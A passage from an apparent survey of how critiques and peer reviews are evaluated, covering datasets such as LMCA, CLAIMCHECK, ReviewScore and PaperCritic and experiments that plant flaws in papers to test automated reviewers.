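A judge might also get a good correlation partly by recognizing who wrote a critique. In the first release, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. Suppose half of the critiques are by people and average 0.4, the other half are by models and average 0.2, and the standard deviation of all the ratings is 0.3. A judge that recognized the author's style and gave every critique its group's average would reach a correlation of 0.33, or a score of 33, without evaluating any arguments. The real figures may differ, but Cooper and colleagues suspected that such shortcuts could produce strong results on the first release.

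One way to reduce this problem is to leave out the model-written critiques. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did so in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, using 763 human-written critiques from LMCA to check whether training models to avoid risk had harmed their judgment. The training had no measurable effect on the judgment of the two Gemma models for which they report results. Before training, the larger model had a rating error of 0.318 and the smaller one 0.355, so they still differed without the most obvious clue to quality. But the researchers' own long critiques would still stand out in this subset, and a test without model-written critiques can't show how well a judge rates them.

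The experts also explained few of their scores. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes an attempt to train a model on LMCA, notes that writing out good reasoning demands much more of experts than giving a score. A model trained on the scores alone could learn to give a zero to the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise without learning what is wrong with the critique.

LMCA can also test how well models write critiques. The researchers ask one model for a new critique of a position, then have a second model rate it, using the rubric and the existing critiques with their expert ratings. They say this produces fairly accurate ratings, but they don't yet include the results in the index. The method should work best when the new critique resembles one that the experts have already rated. If it raises an objection that none of them considered, the second model has to determine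 on its own whether the objection succeeds.

Using the rubric for scientific papers or policy reports would require more fact-checking. Under the rubric, raters verify empirical claims only where this is easy and otherwise use their best guess. That is reasonable for most philosophical arguments. But a critic might tell a school district that a careful trial in a neighboring district found no gain. The critic could have made the trial up, and a rater who doesn't look for it can only guess how much the critique should count.

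## Annotated peer reviews: which claim is disputed, and is it read correctly

Judging a review of a scientific paper can take hours, because it requires checking the review against what the paper reports. Researchers can find many reviews on OpenReview, a website where several machine-learning conferences publish them. Cooper and colleagues had experts estimate how much a critique weakens its target, but annotators of peer reviews usually answer narrower questions, such as which statement the reviewer disputes and whether the reviewer has read it correctly.

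In an early attempt that used one broad label, *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 40 language-technology researchers marked the "deficient" sentences in reviews, such as those that misread the paper or complained without evidence. They marked 6.3% of the sentences in human reviews and 14.0% of those in reviews by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus. In both groups, about 1.4% of all sentences were misunderstandings. These made up 23% of the human reviewers' deficient sentences but only 10% of the models', because the models made many more mistakes of other kinds, especially asking for work outside the paper's scope. Those models are long out of date, but this example shows why later researchers used more precise labels.

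### Linking a criticism to a claim

Ou and colleagues built their CLAIMCHECK dataset from papers that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, rejected in 2023 and 2024. For accepted papers, only the final version is public, so an annotator couldn't tell whether the reviewer had misread something or the authors had since changed it. The annotation has three steps:

1. Weakness identification: the annotator highlights each passage in the review that disputes one or more of the paper's claims. They also rate, from 1 to 5, how likely the passage is to be about something the paper explicitly says. Complaints about unclear writing or missing citations don't count.
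2. Claim association: GPT-4o has already extracted a list of claims from the paper. The annotator picks the ones that the passage disputes and adds any that the model missed.
3. Weakness labelling: the annotator records what kind of problem the reviewer raises, how subjective the criticism is, and how far they agree with it.

A claim is a "target claim" if the criticism clearly disputes its truth or accuracy and a reader can tell this without considering any other claim. The second condition limits targets to the claims the reviewer attacks most directly. When a reviewer of the reading-app report points out that principals moved classes after the draw, the target is the statement that a lottery decided which classes got the app. The criticism also undermines the conclusion that the app works, but only because that conclusion depends on the lottery, so an annotator would not list the conclusion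 as a target.

The restriction makes the task manageable, but the dataset doesn't record how much of a paper depends on the target claim. It assigns one target claim whether a reviewer refutes the paper's main result or a passing remark. The agreement rating doesn't capture this difference either, because its top score is for a criticism that would force the authors to heavily revise or abandon the target claim, however minor that claim is.

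The annotators found 168 weaknesses in 60 reviews of 41 papers, and 120 of them (71%) had at least one target claim. The other 48 aren't necessarily straw men, because a reviewer may have drawn an inference that the paper never states or objected to a general impression that no single sentence conveys. The researchers selected reviews containing words like "overclaim", "unsupported" and "convincing". Reviewers who use these words are more likely than others to be disputing a claim, so the 71% is not an estimate for peer review in general.

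Even experts often disagree about which claim a review disputes. In the five-review pilot, the annotators' F1 was 28.5 out of 100 for exact matches and rose only to 45.8 when similar wording earned partial credit. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because authors tend to repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, and two annotators who pick different versions of the same claim get little or no credit for agreeing. But only one person annotated each review in the main dataset, so many of the 120 links could have been different with another annotator.

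The annotators agreed better on some labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 for whether a criticism concerned novelty, 0.52 for related work and 0.45 for insufficient evidence. It was only 0.18 for contradictory evidence, partly because annotators distinguished "unproven" from "false" in different ways. Agreement was low on how subjective a criticism was and on whether it was right. So these annotators could often tell what sort of complaint a reviewer was making, but were much less consistent about whether to accept it.

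### Models on the same tasks

Ou and colleagues gave similar tasks to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1, all now at least a year and a half old. When the models had to find the target of a human criticism, they agreed with the annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other. They did better at labelling the type of criticism. On novelty, o1 reached an alpha of 0.95 against the human labels, probably because reviewers who question a paper's novelty tend to use the word "novel".

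The researchers also asked the models to make human criticisms more specific. Two judges compared 20 pairs of criticisms for each model without knowing which version was the original, and a tie was the most common verdict for every model. The judges preferred o3-mini's version in 30% of cases but found that it had changed the meaning in 17.5%. In one example, a reviewer quotes a sentence, gives its line number, and asks what evidence supports it. GPT-4o's version drops the quotation marks and the line number and adds a request for experiments or data. It sounds more like a formal review, but the authors would have a harder time finding the disputed sentence.

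In the hardest task, a model got the paper and one claim that a reviewer had criticized, and had to find a weakness in that claim itself. GPT-4o then compared the result with the reviewer's criticism:

| Model | Different issue (%) | Similar issue (%) | Same issue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.9 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| o1 | 83.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 80.5 | 10.2 | 9.3 |

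A model's criticism can differ from the reviewer's and still be right, because a claim can have more than one flaw. Suppose a reviewer says the district's lottery was unfair because principals moved classes afterwards, and a model says it was unfair because two schools drew their own lots. The model's answer would count as different even if both are true. The reviewer could also be mistaken, and then a model should disagree. The researchers didn't measure how often a second human reviewer, given the same claim, would raise the same issue as the first. If that happened only 20% of the time, the models would look no worse than people.

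The better evidence against the models comes from the researchers' inspection of the criticisms. They found generic ones, such as a complaint that the paper lacked precise evidence for the claim, and even some denials that the paper discussed the claim at all. But they don't say how many criticisms had these problems, so the 80% figure can't be used as a failure rate.

### Criticisms that misread the paper

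A critic can dispute the right sentence and still misunderstand it. For their ReviewScore dataset, Ryu and colleagues define a "review point" as a self-contained weakness or question in a review. They call a question misinformed if the paper already answers it, and a weakness misinformed if it is incorrect or contains an incorrect premise about the paper.

The researchers arrived at this definition by having three graduate students rate review points on ten papers by their own standards. The students' complaints fell into five groups: questions that the paper answers, misunderstandings, remarks outside the paper's scope, minor details and unclear points. The researchers kept only the first two groups, because in the other three usually only one student saw a problem. When one student called a point a minor detail, the other two often considered it major. This is a sensible way to get reliable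 labels, but ReviewScore therefore leaves out importance because people disagree about it.

Fifteen graduate students then annotated the ICLR reviews, with three students per paper and 244 hours of work in total. By their final labels, 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. Reviewers who can't find something may tend to ask about it before calling it a flaw, which would explain the difference. The students picked the papers themselves, including some that became famous, such as LoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. The error rate might differ for reviews of more ordinary submissions.

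Agreement varied a lot between the five groups of annotators. Alpha ranged from 0.25 to 0.66, with a median of 0.49, even after annotators had rechecked their disagreements. The researchers traced most of the disagreement to annotators who knew less about the subject of their papers. Annotators need to understand a paper themselves to judge whether a reviewer has misread it.

### Writing out the premises

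Reviewers seldom state all of their premises, so Ryu and colleagues built a system to do it for them:

1. A language model picks out the criticism's conclusion and the reasons that the reviewer gives for it.
2. With the paper as context, the model writes out the full argument, including unstated premises, and translates it into first-order logic, a formal language in which a program can check inferences.
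3. A logic solver tests whether the premises guarantee the conclusion. If they don't, or if the conclusion is itself one of the premises, the model has to try again.
4. The model translates the formulas back into English and judges whether the result is faithful to what the reviewer wrote. If not, it starts over with a note on what went wrong.

The system makes up to ten attempts and needed about three on average. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the model, every final reconstruction was logically valid, compared with 89.5% when the model worked without feedback. Human annotators' ratings of faithfulness rose from 2.9 to 4.5 out of 5.

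Both checks are necessary because a valid argument can misrepresent the reviewer. One reviewer remarks that the authors could have tried a way of choosing examples that needed fewer resources, and that the results would be interesting to see. Without feedback, the model produced a valid argument that made a straw man of the reviewer, concluding that the authors should have tried this method. With feedback, it concluded only that the method would have been interesting to evaluate.

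The bad reason against the district's lottery shows what the logic check adds. The reviewer's conclusion doesn't follow until someone adds another premise:

- Stated premise: the lottery left the choice of classes to chance.
- Unstated premise: if chance decides which classes get the app, the result is undermined.
- Conclusion: the lottery undermines the result.

An annotator who judges the criticism as a whole might give it some credit because its stated premise is true. But the argument fails the solver's check without the unstated premise, which is false.

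A model can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if all of this is true, then so is the conclusion". The solver can't check whether that premise is believable. Sometimes the premise is also empty, as in one published reconstruction, which includes the premise that a paper that fails to provide insights on key questions lacks insights on key questions. A person still has to judge whether the stated reasons support the conclusion, although having that question isolated in a single sentence helps.

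Scoring premises separately also helped three models besides Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the worst-premise rule, F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.48 for GPT-5, from 0.16 to 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 0.15 to 0.30 for DeepSeek-V3. Part of the gain may again be an artefact of F1, but GPT-5's kappa on the 5-point scale also rose, from 0.18 to 0.35.

Even so, the models weren't reliable enough to police reviewers. Across all review points, the eight models had F1 scores between 0.38 and 0.48, and kappas between 0.26 and 0.38. GPT-5 found 57% of the points that experts had labeled misinformed, but only 42% of the points it flagged had that label.

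Some of the models' mistakes were pedantic. A reviewer wrote that a method relies on the prompt "let's do this step by step", but the paper's wording is "let's think step by step". All three experts gave this premise full marks, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 2 out of 5 because of the misquotation. Under the worst-premise rule, that one low score would have been enough to fail the reviewer's whole argument. Other disagreements were about value judgments. When a reviewer called a paper's findings "somewhat trivial", the experts mostly agreed, but two Claude models did not.

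The models also saw only the text and tables of the main paper, without figures or appendices. The broken-lottery reviewer's evidence is a table in an appendix, so a model given the same limited input might well classify that evidence as made up.

### False premises and serious concerns in PaperCritic

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, adds a measure of importance. It defines a criticism as sound if its premises are correct, given the reviewed paper and general knowledge of the field, and as substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that one of the paper's main claims, or the central evidence for it, may not hold.

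Under their rule, one material false premise makes the entire criticism unsound, and a premise is material if the criticism needs it. If a reviewer writes that principals moved seven classes when the table shows six, the error wouldn't make the criticism unsound, because the criticism doesn't need the exact number. But a criticism that the paper "never explains" something would be unsound if the paper explains it even briefly. The rule also applies to false premises phrased as polite questions. If nobody can settle whether a material premise is true, the criticism counts as uncertain, and therefore not sound. A complaint that something is missing counts as sound if the thing really is missing.

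To decide whether a criticism is substantive, an evaluator identifies the main claim it threatens and gives two scores from 0 to 3, both of which must be at least 2. Claim linkage is how directly the criticism bears on that claim. Severity is how much the criticism would damage the claim if the criticism's premises were true. Severity is close to what Cooper and colleagues get by multiplying centrality and strength, but on a much coarser scale.

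Under the three schemes, the six original critiques of the reading-app report would probably get these labels:

| Critique | CLAIMCHECK: target claim | ReviewScore | PaperCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lottery | A lottery decided which classes got the app | Not misinformed | Sound and substantive |
| Figure label | None | Not misinformed | Sound, not substantive |
| Replacing teachers | None | Misinformed | Unsound |
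| More robust analysis | The app improves comprehension, if any | Not misinformed | Uncertain |
| Comparison group | None | Misinformed | Unsound |
| Bad reason against the lottery | The groups were comparable, if the report says so | Misinformed | Unsound |

CLAIMCHECK has no entry for the comparison-group critic because its annotators skip questions that only ask for clarification. ReviewScore puts the broken-lottery critique in the same category as the figure label and the request for more robust analysis. That request is right, since the lottery was broken, but the reviewer shows no sign of knowing it. Only PaperCritic's labels separate the broken-lottery critique, which should worry the district, from the others.

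The schemes also treat omissions differently. Ou and colleagues exclude criticisms of what a paper leaves out, although they consider them valuable and arguably harder to find. This gap is serious because a missing control or comparison can be the worst flaw in a study. The extra-reading critic, for example, objects that the report doesn't account for the additional half hour of reading. ReviewScore and PaperCritic cover such complaints, and an annotator can check them by looking for the missing item. But every paper leaves many things out, so the annotator also has to judge whether the omission matters.

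Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR papers. Human reviewers had written 62% of the criticisms and GPT-5.2 the rest. GPT-5.4 rated 27% sound and substantive, 28% sound but not substantive, and 45% not sound (including uncertain cases). Among the sound criticisms, 95% were clearly linked to a main claim, but only 49% posed at least a moderate risk to it. So a criticism's link to a main claim is weak evidence that the claim is in danger.

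To check the labels, three PhD students rated 226 of the criticisms. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-5.4's was 0.65 for soundness and 0.56 for severity, almost the same as the correlation among the students. That is good for a model, but it also means that the students differed a good deal about which criticisms were serious.

By these labels, about 52% of the model-written criticisms were sound and substantive, compared with 12% of the human ones. This comparison probably overstates the model's advantage. The model was told to concentrate on problems that matter to the paper's main contributions, whereas human reviewers also correct details and ask for clarification. GPT-5.4 was also judging the output of a closely related model, and language models can be biased when they judge such text.

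### Training a model to avoid false premises

Ryu and colleagues then used the labels to train PaperCritic, a small model based on Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to reproduce the criticisms labeled sound and substantive. Then they applied reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote many reviews and received a reward for each. The reward was an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision was the share of the review's points that other models judged sound and substantive, and recall was the share of the paper's known good criticisms that the review covered.

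These are the results on 100 test papers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The scores are averages over papers, so F1 can't be calculated from the other two columns:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0 | 52.1 | 28.7 |
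| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 4B before training | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |

PaperCritic beat Claude Opus 5 with only 4 billion parameters, but unlike the other models, it had been trained for this exact measure. Its lead over DeepSeek is within the margin of error, and its lead over Opus 5 is only just outside it. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, it led both by more, about 11 points. In a small test, seven experts each compared a PaperCritic review with one by DeepSeek, and five preferred PaperCritic's.

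Opus 5 covered far more of the known good criticisms than PaperCritic did, but fewer than a third of its own points counted as good. A typical Opus 5 review had eight points, two or three of them good, and together the eight covered four or five of the roughly six known criticisms. The gap may be partly because one point can cover several known criticisms. Another likely reason is that Opus 5 often found a real problem and then added a false detail, which is enough to make a point unsound. Whether such a point fails to engage the claim depends on how much the false detail matters, which GPT-5.4 judged here.

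The researchers also trained versions with parts of the reward removed. Without the check on soundness, recall stayed about the same, at 53.0, but precision fell from 47.4 to 13.1. This is strong evidence against scoring critiques only by their overlap with good ones, because a model can cover half of the known problems while most of what it writes is wrong or unimportant. Without the reward for coverage, precision rose to 65.0 and recall fell to 10.3, as one would expect from a model that makes a few safe criticisms.

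PaperCritic also developed some verbal habits during reinforcement learning. Afterwards, 72% of its points contained the phrase "can you", compared with none before, and 42% contained "but it is unclear that". Points with these phrases were more often sound, by 15.5 and 10.8 percentage points respectively. The researchers leave the cause open, but the rule for false premises may explain it. A critic who asserts that a method fails can be wrong, while one who asks "can you provide evidence that it works?" only needs the evidence to be missing. In van Laar and Krabbe's terms, the reward may favour challenges over denials. Many of the challenges are good. In one, the model asks for evidence that a paper's adversarial examples resemble the backdoor attacks they are supposed to represent. But a measure that penalises false statements more reliably than it rewards bold ones will tend to produce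 cautious critics.

Training on ICLR papers also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, from 22.7 to 58.7. The gains were smaller in code review (7.2 to 10.5) and legal contract review (13.8 to 20.1). The ability to avoid false premises may transfer between kinds of text better than the ability to find the flaws that matter in each.

### What human and model reviewers criticize

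Other researchers have used labels to compare reviews in bulk. Yang and colleagues took 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 submissions to ICLR 2025 and had Gemma 3 write one review of each submission. They split the reviews into individual weaknesses and questions. The average human review had about 7 weaknesses and 3 questions, and the average Gemma review had 13 weaknesses and 10 questions.

Gemma also labelled each weakness by its subject. Factual and procedural weaknesses concern things like missing information or the design of an experiment. Higher-order weaknesses concern the paper's concepts and contribution, its limitations or its significance for the field. A second set of labels, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, records how the reviewer supports the criticism. A criticism scores 1 for argument depth if the reviewer only asserts it, 2 if they give evidence,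 3 if they also explain why the evidence supports the criticism, 4 if they back up that explanation, and 5 if they deal with a counterargument.

The main differences were:

| Measure | Gemma minus human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that are higher-order | −7.2 points | −0.50 |
| Argument depth, from 1 to 5 | +0.17 | +0.33 |
| Weaknesses that explain why the evidence matters | +12.0 points | +0.47 |
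| Questions that ask for a deep explanation | +5.6 points | +0.32 |
| Questions that connect several parts of the paper | +13.5 points | +0.72 |
| Questions that point towards a revision | −5.9 points | −0.33 |

To get the effect size, the researchers rank the papers by how far the scores of Gemma and the human reviewers differ. They add up the ranks of the papers on which Gemma scored higher, subtract the ranks of those on which the humans did, and divide by the sum of all the ranks. An effect size of −0.50 means that papers on which the humans scored higher account for about 75% of that sum. With more than 11,000 papers, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative than the p-values.

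A larger share of human reviewers' criticisms questioned a paper's ideas and significance, while Gemma more often gave explicit reasons. But Gemma made almost twice as many criticisms, so its average review still contained more higher-order weaknesses, about five compared with about three in a human review. The gap in argument depth is small in absolute terms. The averages were 1.75 and 1.58, so most criticisms by either kind of reviewer came with little or no support.

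A higher-order criticism isn't necessarily more important. The broken-lottery critique would count as procedural, because it concerns how the district ran its trial. The critique about replacing teachers would probably count as conceptual, even though it disputes a claim the district never made. The labels describe what a reviewer talks about, so they would be the same if the reviewer had misread the paper.

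The label for argument is also easy to satisfy. Yang and colleagues call a weakness "expert-like" if it is higher-order and explains why its evidence matters. On the 600 papers that Gemma also reviewed with the expert prompt, 8.8% of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers at a leading conference were expert-like. Gemma's share was 11.6% with the ordinary prompt and 37.7% with the expert one. Since changing the prompt raised Gemma's share to four times that of the human reviewers, the measure probably reflects the form of expert criticism more than its quality. The expert prompt also reduced the share of Gemma's questions that pointed towards a revision from 36% to 31%, compared with 44% for the human reviewers.

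In the researchers' audit of the labels, which covered 150 weaknesses and 150 questions, Gemma's kappas ranged from 0.31 to 0.58. The lowest was for whether a weakness explains why its evidence matters, and that label produced one of the larger differences in the table. Qwen3, another open model, did better on every measure, with kappas from 0.62 to 0.79. The main analysis therefore relied on the less accurate annotator, Gemma, which was also labelling its own reviews. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Qwen3 as the reviewer, the annotator or both, most of the differences kept their direction, so the directions are more trustworthy than the exact sizes.

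## Experiments that plant a flaw in the text

Annotators often disagree about which claim a critic disputes and whether it matters. An experimenter can avoid much of that disagreement by planting a flaw in a text, because they then know where the flaw is and which conclusion depends on it. The same reviewer critiques both the original and the flawed version. If nothing else has changed, a consistent difference between the critiques must be due to the flaw.

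Suppose someone edits the school district's report so that principals, rather than a lottery, decided which classes got the reading app, but leaves the conclusion unchanged. A reviewer who writes the same critique of both versions wasn't using the information about how the district chose the classes. This is a serious problem if the reviewer calls the evidence convincing, but not if the reviewer only discusses the app's price.

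### Findings, conclusions and results

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran an experiment of this kind on papers from AI and language-technology conferences. They started with a model of a paper's "research logic", in which a method produces results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support findings, the contributions that the authors claim to have made. The model defines soundness as follows:

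- A paper is sound only if all of its findings are sound.
- A finding f is sound if and only if every conclusion in a set C(f) is sound and these conclusions jointly support f.
- A conclusion c is sound if and only if every result in a set R(c) is sound and these results jointly support c.
- A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

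Both sets are minimal, so every member is necessary. One unsound result therefore makes a conclusion unsound, which makes the finding and the whole paper unsound.

This model is stricter than most real arguments because it leaves out independent lines of support, such as two separate trials. An edit that counts as fatal in the model may therefore do only moderate damage to the paper.

The model's main advantage is that a reviewer can check most of it without outside knowledge. Judging a method requires familiarity with the field, but a reviewer can tell from the paper alone that a conclusion goes beyond the results. If the reviewer misses such a flaw, unfamiliarity with the literature can't explain it.

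### Damaging edits and neutral edits

Dycke and Gurevych used 133 accepted papers, on the assumption that most of them were sound. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, extracted each paper's research logic and then damaged it in up to three ways, each in a separate copy:

- Finding edit: the model turns a correlation into a cause, reverses the direction of a causal claim, or removes a condition from a conditional one.
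- Conclusion edit: the model adds a result that the experiments never produced. One paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy now also claims "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- Result edit: the model weakens or negates a result but keeps the conclusion that relies on it. In one paper, ChatGPT's consistency score falls from 0.907 to 0.807.

Other copies got neutral edits, which switched between active and passive voice or between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. A language model may write a different review whenever any part of its input changes, so the neutral copies are needed to test whether damaging edits change the reviews more than neutral ones do. There were 391 damaged copies and 540 neutral ones.

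The researchers compared the review of each copy with the same system's review of the original on three measures. A reviewer who notices the flaw should discuss more aspects of the paper's research logic, make a smaller share of positive statements, and give a lower overall score.

They tested 12 reviewing systems, including prompts for general models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, a multi-agent system, and two models fine-tuned on peer reviews. For each system and measure, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model to account for several copies coming from the same paper. They found no significant difference between damaging and neutral edits in any of the 36 tests after correcting for multiple testing. Before the correction, two p-values were below 0.05 (0.011 and 0.035), about as many as 36 tests would produce by chance if the edits had no effect.

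A null result like this could also mean that the measures are too crude. To check, the researchers built an artificial reviewer, the "oracle", which paraphrases the original review, adds a comment about the planted flaw and lowers the score. Its reviews differed significantly on all three measures. The researchers also divided the gap between the average effects of damaging and neutral edits by the standard deviation of the neutral effects. The oracle's average on this scale was 1.70, and the highest for a real system was 0.13.

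### Whether average change is a fair test

A review can't mention everything, and a reviewer may reasonably give the space to another problem, such as a lack of novelty. Dycke and Gurevych therefore require only that reviews of damaged papers be more critical on average, not that every review mention the flaw.

A review can respond to a flaw without becoming more critical. Suppose a reviewer always lists five weaknesses, and in the copy with the planted flaw replaces a complaint about sample size with one about the flaw. The new review engages the flaw, but the number of soundness comments and the share of positive statements stay the same, and the score may too.

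The oracle also sets a high standard, since it mentions the flaw every time. A system that noticed one flaw in ten and otherwise behaved like the oracle would move about a tenth as far, or 0.17, which is close to the result for the most responsive systems. Small effects are hard to detect because the reviews change so much even after neutral edits. On average, the old and new reviews shared only 27% to 57% of their combined distinct statements, depending on the system. So the experiment is strong evidence that these systems didn't notice the flaws reliably, but they may have noticed some.

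Some of the edits may also have been too mild to deserve a comment. Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed poorly, with a chance-corrected score of 0.20. They found some edits ambiguous, such as inserting the word "significant" into a claim. A consistency score of 0.807 instead of 0.907 might still support the same conclusion.

### Counting the reviews that mention the flaw

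One can instead check whether each review mentions the planted flaw. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) did this in *ProReviewer* with 115 papers from Dycke and Gurevych's dataset, each with one damaging edit. Their system, also called ProReviewer, reads a paper section by section and logs claims, open questions and notes. It marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and uses the log to decide what to read next. Every strength or weakness in its final review must cite log entries.

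These are the percentages of planted flaws that appeared among the weaknesses in the reviews:

| System | Underlying model | Finding edits | Result edits | Conclusion edits | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 24 | 29 | 27 | 27 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 9 | 26 | 27 | 21 |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 10 | 20 | 26 | 19 |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3, 8 billion | 12 | 16 | 22 | 17 |
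| AgentReview | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 10 | 16 | 20 | 15 |
| DeepReview | Qwen3, 8 billion | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3, 8 billion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Reviewing systems do sometimes notice flaws of this kind, a possibility the earlier experiment left open. ProReviewer leads AI-Scientist-v2 by about seven papers, and most of that lead comes from finding edits. To notice that a correlation has been rewritten as a cause, a reviewer has to compare the claim with what the experiments could establish, and keeping a record of unverified claims may help.

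ProReviewer also recorded some flaws in its log but left them out of the review, much as Gemma 2 often had three useful critical questions to choose from but picked others. An author who reads only the review can't tell whether the system missed a flaw or found it and left it out.

Other experiments have produced much higher detection rates, but with different errors. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) reported that GPT-4 found the planted error in 7 of 13 short papers. The other six papers didn't contain a complete proof, so GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to find the mistake. Eight other models of the time, including Bard and Vicuna, found none of the errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

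*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes controlled trials in which human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors inserted into a manuscript, and training helped them little. These rates are not directly comparable with the 71%, because the human reviewers did not see Litvak's papers and a detection rate depends at least as much on how hard the errors are to find as on who is looking for them.

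### Distance from the main claim

Detection rates usually count a planted typo the same as a planted contradiction of the main result. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tried to account for a flaw's importance. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each of 257 AI papers into a graph of linked claims, evidence and methods. A main claim has distance 0, and any other statement's distance is the number of links to the nearest main claim. GPT-4.1 then rewrote one passage at each distance to contradict the original, which gave 1,164 altered copies.

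One of the papers is about defending CLIP, a model that relates images to text, against adversarial attacks. At distance 0, the edit changes the claim that CLIP can defend itself with its own image encoder to a claim that the encoder is insufficient. At distance 3, the edit changes technical settings, such as the number of counterattack steps from 2 to 5.

The researchers tested their own system, which outlines a paper, takes detailed notes and only then writes a review, against three older ones. These are the percentages of contradictions found:

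| System | Distance 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system, four reviews | 73 | 47 | 32 | 27 | 21 | 41 |
| Teo and colleagues' system, one review | 61 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 28 |
| LLM-Review with the same Claude model | 35 | 23 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| LLM-Review with its original GPT model | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| AI Reviewer | 11 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
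| AgentReview | 15 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Detection falls steadily with distance, which Teo and colleagues take as a sign that distance measures severity well. But the pattern in the table could arise even if the reviewers had no sense of which flaws matter. Authors tend to repeat their main claims, so a change that contradicts one conflicts with many other sentences. If a paper gives the number of counterattack steps only once, changing it from 2 to 5 creates no conflict, and no reviewer could find it.

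Distance is also different from centrality. The table that shows principals moving classes after the draw is in an appendix, probably several links from the claim that the app works, but it discredits the whole trial. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) instead sorts planted errors by whether a reviewer can identify them within one section or has to compare sections, as with the broken lottery.

### Quoting a claim without examining it

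A review can contain a wrong number because the reviewer has caught the error, or because the reviewer has copied it. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, studied how reviewers respond to such numbers as part of a project on checking AI-written papers. They took 60 recent papers and changed either one or five numbers in the prose of each, so that every altered number contradicted the rest of the paper. In other copies they deleted the same five numbers, or removed the experiments section and every table. Three Claude models reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 100:

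| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that quote the wrong number, if there is one | 57% | 62% | 72% |
| Reviews that quote at least one, if there are five | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| Drop in score, one wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Drop in score, five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Drop in score, five deleted numbers | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Drop in score, no experiments or tables | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
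| Typical difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the scores barely fell. For Haiku and Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the difference in score between two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers see the errors but don't let them affect the score. The counts don't fully support the claim that reviewers see the errors, because they include any review that repeats a wrong value in its summary, weaknesses or questions, whether or not the reviewer disputes it. If a paper's accuracy was 81.8% and the altered sentence gives 84.8%, a reviewer who praises the "84.8% accuracy" in the summary counts the same as one who points out that the table gives a different figure. With five wrong numbers, a reviewer who had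 a 40% chance of quoting each one, without checking any, would quote at least one 92% of the time.

The researchers checked for coincidences and found that between 6% and 14% of the reviews of unaltered papers contained one of the values planted in the altered ones. But this shows only that wrong values rarely appear in a review unless they are in the paper. Estimating how many reviewers were simply copying would require knowing how often reviews of the unaltered paper quote the correct number from the same sentence.

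The models can recognize the errors under easier conditions. In a pilot, judges shown the unaltered paper next to the version with five wrong numbers preferred the unaltered paper in 88% to 94% of pairs. Their explanations showed that they had compared the two versions and checked some of the arithmetic.

The small drops in score are partly defensible. The rest of the paper still contained or implied the correct values, so a reviewer might treat a wrong number in the text as a slip that is easy to fix. Haiku's scores are harder to defend, because they didn't fall even when a paper had no experiments or tables. A review score can therefore stay the same whether or not the reviewer has noticed a problem, which is another reason to interpret the unchanged scores in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment cautiously.

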